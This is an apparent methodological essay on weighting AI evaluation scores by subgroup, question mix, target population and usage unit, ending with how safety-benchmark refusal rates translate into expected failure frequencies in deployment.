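To reweight inside each language, the evaluator needs to know how many of its requests are hard. Often only the totals are known, such as that 70 percent of all requests are hard and 50 percent are in Spanish. These totals still limit how far the two categories can overlap. If a group makes up a share g of requests and a share H of all requests is hard, then

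max(0, g + H − 1) ≤ share of requests that are hard and from the group ≤ min(g, H)

With g = 0.50 and H = 0.70, hard Spanish requests make up between 20 and 50 percent of all requests. Since half of all requests are Spanish, between 40 and 100 percent of Spanish requests are hard. The same limits apply to English. The two shares must average 70 percent, so if 40 percent of English requests are hard, all Spanish ones are.

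The table gives the possible scores when the languages are the same size and when English makes up 80 percent of requests.

| Group | Share of requests | Possible hard share | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either language, equal sizes | 50% | 40–100% | 0.40–0.70 | 0.60–0.72 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| English, larger group | 80% | 62.5–87.5% | 0.46–0.59 | 0.63–0.68 | 0.09 to 0.16 |
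| Spanish, smaller group | 20% | 0–100% | 0.40–0.90 | 0.60–0.80 | −0.10 to 0.20 |

With equal-sized groups, the two models' score ranges overlap between 0.60 and 0.70, but Model B leads in both languages whatever the exact mix of requests. This is because both models face the same requests, and the hard share is at least 40 percent, above the one third at which they score equally. The evaluator should calculate limits for the difference between the models as well as for each score. *Bounding MrP* shows that the method extends to differences between estimates, and uses standard optimisation software to find the limits when there are many variables.

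When Spanish makes up only 20 percent of requests, the totals are consistent with any share of Spanish requests being hard, so either model could be better for Spanish speakers. Totals generally provide the least information about small groups, which are often the ones an evaluator most wants to check.

These calculations assume that each model's scores on easy and hard questions are the same in both languages. If model B scored 0.30 on hard Spanish questions, which model scored higher overall would also depend on the missing information. With equal-sized groups, model B's overall score could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.60, while model A's would still be 0.55.

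*Bounding MrP* found a similar pattern in estimates of support for four Swiss referendums across 26 cantons. The census didn't record party identification, so the only data on it were the parties' vote shares in each canton. The limits were narrow compared with the differences between cantons. In three of the four referendums, even the least accurate set of estimates within the limits was closer to the actual results than estimates weighted by census variables alone. But the model assumed that party and the census variables had separate effects, and the limits widened substantially when their effects were allowed to interact.

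Raking always gives an answer within these limits, but not necessarily the correct one. In the original test, difficulty is unrelated to language, so raking to equal language shares and 70 percent hard questions makes both languages 70 percent hard. If the test instead has 50 hard questions in English and 150 in Spanish, raking to the same totals makes English 57 percent hard and Spanish 83 percent hard. Both answers match everything the evaluator knows about deployment. They differ only because raking preserves the association between language and difficulty in the test set.

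An evaluator might instead ask an AI model to estimate the missing combinations. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested this kind of estimate by comparing linked answers from American surveys with predictions from Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer. Among men who said they had traditional values, Jev predicted that 16 percent would see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, but in the survey data 56 percent did. Reversing the order in which Jev filled in two answers changed the estimated combinations in both cases tested. These results come from one version of one model and a small set of questions, but they are a reason to check such estimates against real joint data.

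*Bounding MrP* points out that the midpoint of the limits isn't a natural best guess either. The lower or upper limit can still be useful as a worst case. A small amount of joint data may help more. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the evaluator concludes from a labeled sample of Spanish requests that at most 85 percent are hard. Then at least 55 percent of English requests must be hard, and model B's lead in English is at least 6.5 points instead of at least 2.

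### Which mix should a subgroup score use?

Even when the evaluator knows the mix of questions each group asks, they can reasonably calculate a subgroup score in two ways. An own-mix score weights the cells by that group's mix. A common-mix score gives every group the same cell weights, so it shows how the groups would compare if they asked the same mix of questions.

Suppose two equal-sized groups use a model that scores 0.90 on easy questions and 0.60 on hard ones, regardless of which group asks. Easy questions make up 80 percent of the first group's questions and 40 percent of the second group's.

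| | Own mix | Common mix, 60% easy |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Second group | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The own-mix scores show that the model fails 16 percent of the first group's requests and 28 percent of the second group's. Someone deciding where to improve the product needs these figures. The common-mix scores show that the model does equally well for both groups on questions of the same difficulty. They would help someone check whether the model responds differently to the groups themselves. Public health statisticians make a similar distinction. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* recommends unadjusted rates for setting priorities within an area and standardised rates for comparisons between areas.

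A group can have the higher own-mix score even when the model does worse for that group at both levels of difficulty. For example, if the model scored only 0.85 on the first group's easy questions and 0.50 on its hard ones, that group's own-mix score would be 0.78, still above the second group's 0.72.

Thurber, Thandrayen and colleagues (2021), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give a real example from five Australian states and territories. In 2016 the unadjusted death rate was 414 per 100,000 among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and 665 among non-Indigenous people. The Indigenous rate was higher in every age group, and was lower overall only because the Indigenous population was much younger.

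The size of the gap depends on which population supplies the common mix:

| Age distribution | Indigenous rate | Non-Indigenous rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own | 414 | 665 | −250 | 0.62 |
| Australian population, 2001 | 908 | 565 | 343 | 1.61 |
| Indigenous population, 2016 | 418 | 204 | 214 | 2.05 |

The Australian standard gives more weight to old people, who die at high rates in both groups, so the difference is larger but the ratio is smaller. Under that standard, the Indigenous rate is also more than twice its actual level. Thurber and colleagues recommend using the Indigenous population's own age distribution when a single figure is necessary, because the result is closer to that population's experience. They also recommend publishing the rates for each age group. Neither ratio shows that Indigenous people died at nearly four times the non-Indigenous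 rate at ages 25 to 34, but at 1.12 times that rate at ages 75 and over.

An AI evaluator could likewise use the question mix of the group that concerns them most. In the easy and hard example, this would be the second group's mix, with 40 percent easy questions. That group keeps its actual score of 0.72, and the first group also scores 0.72 on that mix.

Subgroup and overall scores can conflict again when the evaluator uses common-mix scores. Suppose the two groups keep their earlier difficulty mixes, but the evaluator compares two models whose scores also differ between groups.

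| | Easy, A | Easy, B | Hard, A | Hard, B | Common mix, A | Common mix, B | Own mix, A | Own mix, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Second group | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Model A leads in both groups on the common mix, but model B leads overall by 0.76 to 0.74, because the deployment-weighted overall score averages each group's score on its own mix. An evaluator who publishes common-mix scores should label them as a comparison between groups and publish the own-mix scores next to the overall score.

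### When does a common mix hide a real disadvantage?

Comparing groups on the same mix of cases removes any part of a gap that comes from differences in their mixes, which is a problem if those differences are part of the disadvantage. *Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities* (2025) explains that comparing hospitals among patients with similar clinical characteristics blocks any effect that works through those characteristics. If one group arrives at hospital sicker because it had less access to a family doctor, the adjusted comparison leaves out the harm from that lack of access.

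In AI evaluations, this can happen because of how the evaluator defines difficulty. Suppose the two groups in the first example ask the same 100 questions, one in English and the other in Spanish, and the evaluator labels a question hard if most models get it wrong. If models often misunderstand Spanish, 60 questions might count as hard in Spanish and only 20 in English. The model's own-mix scores would be 0.84 in English and 0.72 in Spanish, and the entire gap would be due to language. The common mix would still give both groups 0.78. The evaluator can avoid this by having people rate the difficulty of each underlying question and using the same rating for its translation.

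In other cases, a common mix can show that a gap came from the composition of the test. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) tested three speech-recognition models on commands spoken by 593 people. In the raw data, the error rate for men was about twice that for women, and people aged 31 to 45 had the highest error rate of any age group. But the men were much more likely than the women to be Black. When the study compared groups that differed in only one recorded characteristic, the overall gaps by age and gender disappeared, while Black speakers still had higher error rates.

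Matching people this closely leaves few in each group. Herron and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 35 speakers per group, so some gaps that didn't appear could still exist but be too small for this dataset to detect. They also note that the right comparison depends on the question. Giving everyone similar texts isolates the effect of a speaker's voice, but if the groups use different words in real life, it misrepresents the bias they experience.

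Multilingual evaluations involve a similar choice between translating one set of questions and collecting local ones for each language. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark covering 31 languages, compares the two. The choice changed the average score across models by almost 15 percentage points in some languages but did not change the ranking of the models. Translated questions may therefore be good enough for choosing a model but misleading about which languages need improvement.

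Even the ranking of models can change when local knowledge matters. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared how 29 models ranked on translated MMLU questions and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Agreement between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no association, was as high as 0.89 for tests based on school and professional curricula, but only 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. The Swedish test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, so its format may explain part of the difference.

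### Do subgroup gaps show unfairness?

Disaggregated evaluation reports a model's score separately for each subgroup. Even the best possible predictor will usually score differently across subgroups whose data differ, however large and representative the dataset is. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) therefore argue, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, that a gap between subgroup scores is not reliable evidence that a model is unfair, though people often treat it that way.

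Suppose a hospital can divide patients into those with a 5 percent risk of a disease and those with a 40 percent risk, but knows nothing else about them. The most accurate prediction is that nobody has the disease, which is right for 95 percent of low-risk patients and 60 percent of high-risk patients. Accuracy is then 88 percent in a group where 80 percent of patients are low-risk, and 74 percent in a second group where 40 percent are. No model with the same information could be more accurate for either group, so the hospital could equalise accuracy only by making worse predictions for the first group.

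Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to determine when a difference in mix can explain such gaps. The table lists their four basic cases for a model that makes the best possible use of its inputs.

| Case | How the groups differ | What can account for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Their inputs differ, but the same inputs imply the same risk | The mix of inputs |
| Outcome shift | Their inputs are alike, but the same inputs imply different risks | The mix of predicted risks, if the model uses group membership |
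| Label shift | The outcome is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it | The mix of outcomes, if the model does not use group membership |
| Presentation shift | The outcome is equally common but looks different in each group | The mix of predicted risks, if the model uses group membership |

In covariate and outcome shift, the inputs affect the outcome, as smoking affects the risk of heart disease. In label and presentation shift, the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. The hospital example is covariate shift. If the same symptoms implied a higher risk in one group, matching the groups on symptoms would not remove the gap, and a model that ignored group membership would make worse predictions than it could by using it.

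To test these explanations, the researchers reweight the whole population to match a subgroup's mix and compare the result with the subgroup's actual score. In the first easy and hard example, the second group scores 0.72. The whole population also scores 0.72 when reweighted so that 40 percent of its questions are easy, so difficulty accounts for the gap.

This comparison can understate a disadvantage because the population includes the subgroup. Suppose the model scores only 0.50 on the second group's hard questions, which lowers its score for that group to 0.66. Three quarters of all hard questions come from that group, so the model's score for the reweighted population is 0.675, only 0.015 higher. For the first group alone, the model would score 0.72 on the same mix of questions, which is 0.06 higher than for the second group. Pfohl and colleagues also describe ways to compare two subgroups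 directly, though some of these can produce extreme weights.

Their simulations, which trained each model on 50,000 cases and tested it on 20,000, generally agreed with the theory. They then used Californian census data from 2013 to 2018 to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. People's other characteristics explained more of the racial and ethnic differences in income than in insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, so a gap in insurance predictions could partly reflect a model's failure to use relevant information.

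An adjusted comparison also doesn't show whether a gap is unavoidable or due to a poor model. In the easy and hard example, the common-mix gap is zero, but raising the score on hard questions from 0.60 to 0.85 would change the own-mix scores to 0.89 and 0.87, shrinking the gap between them from 12 points to 2. Most of that gap therefore came from a weakness that a better model could fix. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and focus on the best possible predictors. Their argument is therefore weaker for many questions put to language models, such as mathematics problems, because these have correct answers that a better model could find, whereas nobody can know for certain which patient will fall ill.

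The data can also misrepresent the groups. If the chance that a case enters the dataset depends on both its outcome and its group, even the best predictor for the collected data may be systematically wrong for one group in the real population. Neither the raw nor the adjusted gap can be used to detect this error without assumptions about how cases entered the dataset. The approach also assumes the recorded outcomes are accurate and that better predictions serve every group's interests.

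For these reasons, Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting adjusted comparisons together with ordinary subgroup scores. Ordinary scores, computed on each subgroup's own mix of cases, show how often the model fails that subgroup, whatever the cause, and a gap between them can point to a serious fault. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used an algorithm to search chest X-rays for groups on which a model did badly. The algorithm found groups with accuracy below 60 percent, compared with around 90 percent in most groups. Dividing patients by recorded characteristics had not exposed these failures.

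*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports accuracy between 0.61 and 0.92 across similar groups, and notes that differences in how common the condition was may explain part of this range. But in one group, the model flagged 98 percent of patients with an enlarged heart and 98 percent of those without one. Differences in prevalence can't explain that false-alarm rate, because it counts only patients without the condition. An evaluator who dismissed every gap that might reflect the mix of cases could have missed this problem. Groups found by searching for poor results can, by chance, look worse than they are, so the evaluator should check them on new data.

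### A table for checking consistency

Readers can check the overall and subgroup scores if the report gives each cell's score, its number of test cases and both sets of weights. The following table gives these figures for the original two models, with half of requests in each language. It assumes that 60 percent of English requests and 80 percent of Spanish requests are hard.

| Cell | Test cases | Weight in overall score | Weight within language | Model A | Model B |
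|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, easy | 400 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| English, hard | 100 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Spanish, easy | 400 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Spanish, hard | 100 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| English score | 500 | | | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Spanish score | 500 | | | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Overall score | 1,000 | | | 0.55 | 0.66 |

A cell's weight within its language should equal its weight in the overall score divided by the language's total weight. For hard Spanish questions, this is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. If the evaluator had not reweighted the subgroup scores, the weights within each language would be 0.80 for easy questions and 0.20 for hard ones, and the mismatch would be obvious. If the report also includes common-mix scores, their weights need a separate column.

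The case counts show how much evidence supports each score. Model A's Spanish score has a standard error of 3.9 points, mostly because 100 hard questions carry 80 percent of the weight. The report should also give the standard error of the difference between the models, which readers can't calculate from this table.

A reader can use the table to check scores for any subgroup made up of its cells. To check scores by age as well as language, the table would need a cell for every combination of age, language and difficulty. With five age groups, it would have 20 cells with an average of 50 test cases each. If the evaluator smooths scores for cells that are too small to give reliable ones, the table should show both the original scores and the smoothed scores used in the totals.

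## Which population should the weights describe?

Weights can be consistent across every score in a report and still describe the wrong population. An evaluator can usually justify several target populations, each suited to a different decision. The table applies weights for six of them to the model from the first example, which scores 0.80 on coding tasks, 0.60 on health questions and 0.90 on casual conversation.

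| Target | Coding | Health | Casual | Score | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent traffic of the same product | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Whether to replace the current model |
| Public chat logs | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.83 | How models from different developers compare |
| Planned customer group (a clinic) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.66 | Whether the clinic should buy it |
| Expected future mix | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.76 | How to prepare for a launch |
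| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.77 | Where the model needs work |
| Severity weights | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.66 | Whether the expected harm is acceptable |

The model gives the same answers in every row, but its score ranges from 0.66 to 0.83.

Recent traffic is the natural choice for a developer replacing one model with another, because mostly the same people will use the product right after the switch. It leaves out people who tried the product and gave up, and requests that users stopped sending because the old model handled them badly. Outsiders rarely have access to traffic data.

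Anyone can check weights taken from a public chat log, but the log only describes the people who use that site. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes that Arena collected between April and July 2025. About 30 percent of the prompts concerned software development or AI. In OpenAI's first large study of ChatGPT messages, computer programming accounted for 4.2 percent in June 2025, according to Gizmodo. The two studies define their categories differently, but that probably doesn't explain a sevenfold gap. The Arena log also contains more than 1,000 bare greetings and 205 versions of a question about how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", which people ask to test models.

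A planned customer group can differ just as much from the average user. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 57 percent of messages from people in computing and mathematical jobs are work-related, while Gizmodo reports 27 percent for all users. In India, 18- to 24-year-olds send the largest share of messages, according to OpenAI. Weights based on one customer leave out other people who might later get access, and the customer's staff may use a tool differently once their employer provides it. Weights based on a forecast of future use can include those changes, but nobody can check the forecast before release.

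Equal weights are useful when an evaluator has no usage data or wants weak areas to stand out. They don't reflect how often people make requests in each category, and they depend on how the evaluator defines the categories. If the evaluator split health into physical and mental health, and the model scored 0.60 on both, health would count for half of the overall score instead of a third, and the overall score would fall from 0.77 to 0.73.

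The severity weights in the last row are each category's share of recent traffic multiplied by the assumed harm of a mistake (2 for coding, 10 for health and 1 for casual conversation), then divided by the sum of these products, 3.8. Gans similarly suggests weighting scenarios by both how often they occur and how much harm errors cause. Multiplying the resulting score's failure rate, 0.342, by 3.8 gives the expected harm per request, 1.3. The harm values are judgments, though, and lowering the one for health from 10 to 5 would raise the score from 0.66 to 0.70. Evaluators can also give extra weight to vulnerable users, such as children or people in distress. Either way, the score no longer shows what a typical user experiences.

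### Messages, users or tasks?

A statement like "30 percent of use concerns health" is incomplete without a unit, such as messages or users. Suppose nine users send 10 messages each, on which the model scores 0.90, and a tenth user sends 90 messages, on which it scores 0.50. The average score is 0.70 if every message counts equally and 0.86 if every user does. The table adds other units, assuming the tenth user is a programmer who works on three projects and gets long replies. Tokens are the pieces of words a model processes.

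| Unit | Nine light users | Heavy user | Heavy user's weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 9 | 1 | 10% | 0.86 |
| Conversations | 45 | 10 | 18% | 0.83 |
| Messages | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Tokens | 18,000 | 90,000 | 83% | 0.57 |
| Tasks started | 45 | 3 | 6% | 0.88 |
| Tasks completed | 41 | 1 | 2% | 0.89 |

The per-user average suits someone who wants to know how many people the product serves well. The per-message average describes the system's typical reply, and the per-conversation average describes a typical visit. Tokens roughly track computing costs, so weighting by them shows roughly how much of the developer's computing spending goes to good answers. Tasks are probably closest to what users care about, but someone has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Counting only completed tasks is a mistake, because every failure then reduces the weight of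 the user who experienced it. Accuracy on attempted questions has the same fault.

The per-message average minus the per-user average equals the covariance between users' message counts and their scores, divided by the mean number of messages per user. In this example, that is −2.88 / 18 = −0.16. If heavy users got the same scores as everyone else, the covariance would be zero and either unit would give the same average.

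Gans derives a related formula for the effect of heavy users on an average. Let CV be the standard deviation of a quantity divided by its mean. Sampling in proportion to that quantity multiplies its average by 1 + CV². The ten users send 18 messages on average, with a standard deviation of 24, so a randomly chosen message comes from a user who sends, on average, 18 × (1 + (24/18)²) = 50 messages. Gans applies the formula to regions of the task space that a model knows little about. In his baseline case CV is 1, so a benchmark that counts each region equally measures only half the error that users experience.

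Per-message weights also make the estimate less precise. One person gets half of the weight, so by Kish's formula the ten users give an estimate only as precise as 3.6 equally weighted users would.

The unit affects published figures too. For its first study, OpenAI sampled conversations and picked one message from each. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* reports that later data came from sampling messages directly, which changed some of the reported shares. A coding session of 50 messages has 50 times as many chances of selection as a single question under the newer method, but the same chance under the older one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English make up more than half of active users. An evaluator can't use that figure as the non-English share of messages without knowing how many messages each group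 sends.

### What the usage studies cover

*What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that OpenAI's first study used 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. Practical guidance, such as tutoring, made up 28.3 percent of use, writing 28.1 percent, and seeking information 21.3 percent.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the most recent edition of its figures, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It includes only accounts that individuals manage and leaves out enterprise use and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The methodology for an earlier edition lists further exclusions: users who gave an age under 18, users who opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts.

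These exclusions are reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but they make the data a poor source of weights for a safety evaluation. They remove users whom OpenAI banned for trying to write malware, 15-year-olds who give their real age and ask about self-harm, and anyone who deletes a distressing conversation. An evaluator who took weights from this data would give such requests too little weight and couldn't tell from the data by how much.

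The Anthropic Economic Index is a similar series on how people use Claude. Coding was the largest use in its 2025 editions, so weights based on ChatGPT usage would fit Claude poorly.

OpenAI's monthly sample is large enough to estimate global shares, but not shares for narrow groups such as one topic within one region. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* lists the sample size as 100,000 messages and cautions that figures based on small parts of it vary more. If a region supplies 1 percent of the messages and a topic makes up 2 percent of those, the region's share for that topic is based on about 20 messages, and its standard error is more than a fifth of the share itself.

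The mix can also change quickly. Gizmodo reports that the work-related share of ChatGPT use fell from about 47 percent in June 2024 to 27 percent a year later. OpenAI's researchers attribute the fall mainly to changes in what existing users asked for, and less to new users. If a model scored 0.70 on work and 0.90 on everything else, the fall in work use alone would raise its usage-weighted score by four points. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people aged 35 or over in France and Czechia increased their share of messages by more than 10 percentage points in a year. Any published set of usage weights therefore needs a date.

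### Use that responds to the model

People bring harder tasks to a system that can handle them, so traffic from an old model is a biased target for its successor. Suppose 20 percent of requests to the old model are hard. A new model scores 0.95 on easy requests and 0.70 on hard ones, which gives a deployment-weighted score of 0.90 on the old traffic. After release, users notice the improvement, and the share of hard requests rises to 50 percent. The new model's overall score is now 0.825, even though it does as well on each kind of request as it did in testing. The forecast was 7.5 points too high, which is the change in the hard share (0.30) times the difference between the two scores (0.25).

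OpenAI's data fit this pattern but don't prove it. After OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, messages about making or analysing media rose to 7.8 percent of the total, and to more than 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia. But the share had been rising all year, so the release may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI also found that six months after signing up, people send 50 percent more messages a day than they did at first and have tried twice as many kinds of task, though the count of tasks is cumulative and can't fall. Neither result separates the effect of a better model from the effect of practice.

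Users may also avoid tasks that a model does badly. In Gans's theoretical model, users who can tell which answers are unreliable stop relying on the system where it is weak. The average score over the remaining requests then looks good partly because the difficult ones are missing. Gans recommends reporting the share of tasks for which people rely on the system alongside the value they get from it. He also describes how users can keep avoiding a kind of task after a new model can do it, because they never try it again. Traffic would then change more slowly than the model does.

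A developer can't avoid this problem by collecting more old traffic. A better approach is to calculate the score for several plausible mixes, such as 20, 35 and 50 percent hard requests, and compare those mixes with the actual one after release.

### Proposals for declaring a target

MixEval, released in 2024, was an early attempt to give a benchmark a realistic mix of questions. It matched questions that people had asked on the web to similar questions from existing benchmarks. The web questions determined how often each subject appeared, and the benchmark questions came with answer keys that made them easy to grade. However, the models still answered tidy benchmark questions, so the method has to assume stability within cells. Web questions also differ from requests to an assistant, which may include a long document or ask the system to carry out a task.

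Gans proposes that benchmarks publish scores for a few standard environments, such as consumer chat, enterprise office work and coding assistance. For each environment, an evaluator would weight the benchmark's category scores using usage logs or similar data. Benchmarks would still report the ordinary average, along with a measure of how uneven the results are, such as the score in the worst categories. They would report tests of rare but serious failures separately. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, belongs with these tests because it was never meant to represent normal use.

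His model also implies that the choice of weights affects what developers improve. In his bridge example, a pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span reduces users' average error 16 times as much as one in the middle of a 2-metre span. On a benchmark that counts spans equally, both pylons would raise the score equally. This result assumes that requests arrive evenly across the bridge. Gans doesn't test the proposal on real benchmarks or buyers. Most usable logs belong to the developers whose models the scores would rank, so an outside body would need a way to check the weights.

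Jung and colleagues instead let each user of a leaderboard choose the weights. They sorted the Arena prompts into 8 broad topics, 53 narrower ones and 400 small clusters, and built an interface where users can select topics, read the prompts in each, adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes. This is useful because a model's rank can vary widely by topic. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis, one of the narrower topics.

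Ten people tried the interface in 45-minute sessions. All had experience developing or evaluating AI models, and they included engineers, a credit-risk data analyst, a security consultant, a university lecturer and graduate students. Each had to choose the best of ten models for a particular use, such as a tutoring chatbot, while thinking aloud.

Several participants removed prompts that fell under a broad topic but were irrelevant to their work. One ignored a model's 100 percent win rate in mathematics education because it came from too few votes, and another added related topics to get a larger sample. Two doubled the weight of topics they considered important. A participant evaluating models for mathematics teaching noticed that one model was bad at comparing decimals but gave this little importance, because students could probably compare decimals themselves.

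These observations suggest that practitioners can set weights thoughtfully when they can see the underlying prompts. The study didn't measure whether they chose better models, and ten volunteers from a mailing list can't show how most buyers would behave. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims, their organisation's biases or a poor understanding of the task. The interface also shows the ranking while users adjust the weights, so someone with a favourite model could keep changing them until that model came first. Writing down the weights beforehand would prevent this, but it would stop users from correcting a topic that turns out to contain the wrong prompts.

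User-set weights can't fix a poor measure of quality either. On mathematics prompts where two AI models judged only one of the two answers correct, Arena's voters preferred that answer 74 percent of the time.

### Should small groups count for more than their share?

Usage weights give every request the same importance, which is their main attraction. If a model's usage-weighted score rises and the mix of requests stays the same, more requests get a good answer. Under any other weighting, a model that serves most people worse can score higher.

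The main objection to weighting by usage is that rare requests barely affect the score. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that conversations about relationships, feelings and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of the total in OpenAI's first study. It also describes growing concern about people who develop harmful thoughts after long hours with chatbots. If a new model scored 30 points lower on these conversations, its usage-weighted score would fall by only 0.6 points, less than the standard error of 1.65 points in the 1,000-case test described earlier. Yet ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and 1.9 percent of that is over 47 million.

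Equal weights don't necessarily solve this, because the protection they give a small group depends on how many categories the evaluator uses. With the 8 broad topics that Jung and colleagues used, each would get 12.5 percent of the weight, and a 30-point drop in one of them would lower the overall score by almost four points. With their 53 narrower topics, each would get 1.9 percent, the same as usage weights give personal conversations. Severity weights can protect a small group more reliably, but only if people agree on how bad each kind of failure is.

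With minimum standards, an evaluator doesn't have to express everything in one set of weights. The evaluator could require a score of at least 0.80 in every named subgroup, then use the usage-weighted score to choose among the models that pass. This rule preserves subgroup consistency if the overall score averages the subgroup scores with the same weights for every model, because a model that beats a passing model in every subgroup also passes and has a higher overall score.

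The rule can lead to worse results for most users. Suppose model A scores 0.95 for 98 percent of users and 0.78 for the other 2 percent, while model B scores 0.85 for everyone. Only model B passes, and choosing it lowers the score by ten points for the 98 percent and raises it by seven for the 2 percent. That may be right if failures in the small group lead to serious injury, but it is hard to justify if they are minor inconveniences. Some subgroups also ask harder questions than others, so there may be no available model that meets the standard for all of them.

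Minimum standards also require far more test cases. Suppose a model's true score is 0.85 in each of 20 subgroups, the minimum is 0.80, and each subgroup has 100 separate test cases. The model has about a 7 percent chance of failing in any given subgroup and about a 75 percent chance of failing in at least one. A model with a true score of 0.75 in a subgroup would pass there about 15 percent of the time. With 400 cases per subgroup, the first model's chance of failing in at least one drops to about 5 percent, but the test grows from 2,000 cases to 8,000. An evaluator who can't run that many could set minimum standards only for the few subgroups where failures do the most harm, and should name them before seeing any scores.

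## Do deployment-weighted safety estimates predict what happens after release?

A deployment-weighted safety score is a forecast of how often a system will misbehave in use, so a developer can check it by measuring the same misbehaviour after release. OpenAI did this for one of its models in 2026. Three quarters of its forecasts were within a factor of two of the rates it later measured, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

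### From failure rates to expected frequencies

A safety benchmark usually reports how often a model fails on prompts about one kind of harm. To estimate how often that failure will occur in deployment, an evaluator multiplies the failure rate by that kind of harm's share of requests:

expected frequency = failure rate in the category × the category's share of all requests

If a model fails on 1 percent of requests in a category that makes up 5 percent of use, we expect 500 failures from that category per million requests across all use. If the category makes up only 0.05 percent of use, we expect 5. Adding up the expected failures from every category gives the deployment-weighted failure rate per million requests.

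After reviewing 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) recommend this conversion. They found that 79 percent of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity. Their example uses an old model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, with refusal rates from the AIR 2024 safety benchmark and shares from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Any answer other than a refusal counts as a failure.

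| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Expected non-refusals per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The refusal rates are all between 80 and 98 percent, but the expected frequencies differ by a factor of about 1,000.

These figures follow the paper's appendix because the table in its main text swaps the refusal rates and expected frequencies for violence and sexual content, but leaves the shares in the right rows. The correct expected frequencies are 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content. Recalculating them from the table's inputs doesn't fix the error, because the swapped refusal rates give 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content.

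Yu and colleagues write that the conversion preserves model rankings, which is true within a category because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same share. But it can change how models rank on the total, as it does for two other models in their appendix.

| | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, self-harm | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Refusal rate, hate and toxicity | 91.0% | 82.2% |
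| Refusal rate, violence and extremism | 82.8% | 79.3% |
| Refusal rate, sexual content | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Average of the four | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Expected non-refusals per 100,000 requests | 2,000 | 1,370 |

Claude 3 Opus refuses more often in three of the four categories and on average. But it refuses less often in the category that makes up most of the relevant requests, so its expected total is almost 50 percent higher.

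Neither total estimates harm, because a model that answers a question about self-harm with good advice and a helpline number is counted as not refusing. Requests in the same cell may also differ between the two datasets, in which case stability within cells fails. Benchmark authors write prompts that a model should refuse, while the violent requests in a chat log may include scenes for novels that a model can reasonably write.

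The conversion can also confuse a model's behaviour with its popularity. Yu and colleagues tested how current chatbots respond to US teenagers with mental health problems, then multiplied the results by estimates of how many teenagers use each product. For scenarios about suicide attempts, they estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's burden of potential harm is about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate responses at the same rate, 12.5 percent, but the researchers assign GPT-5.6 Sol about 20 times as many conversations. Divided by the number of conversations, the burden is higher for Claude Sonnet 5, at 0.52 compared with 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The total would help a health agency decide which company to contact first, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation.

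### Estimating rare harms

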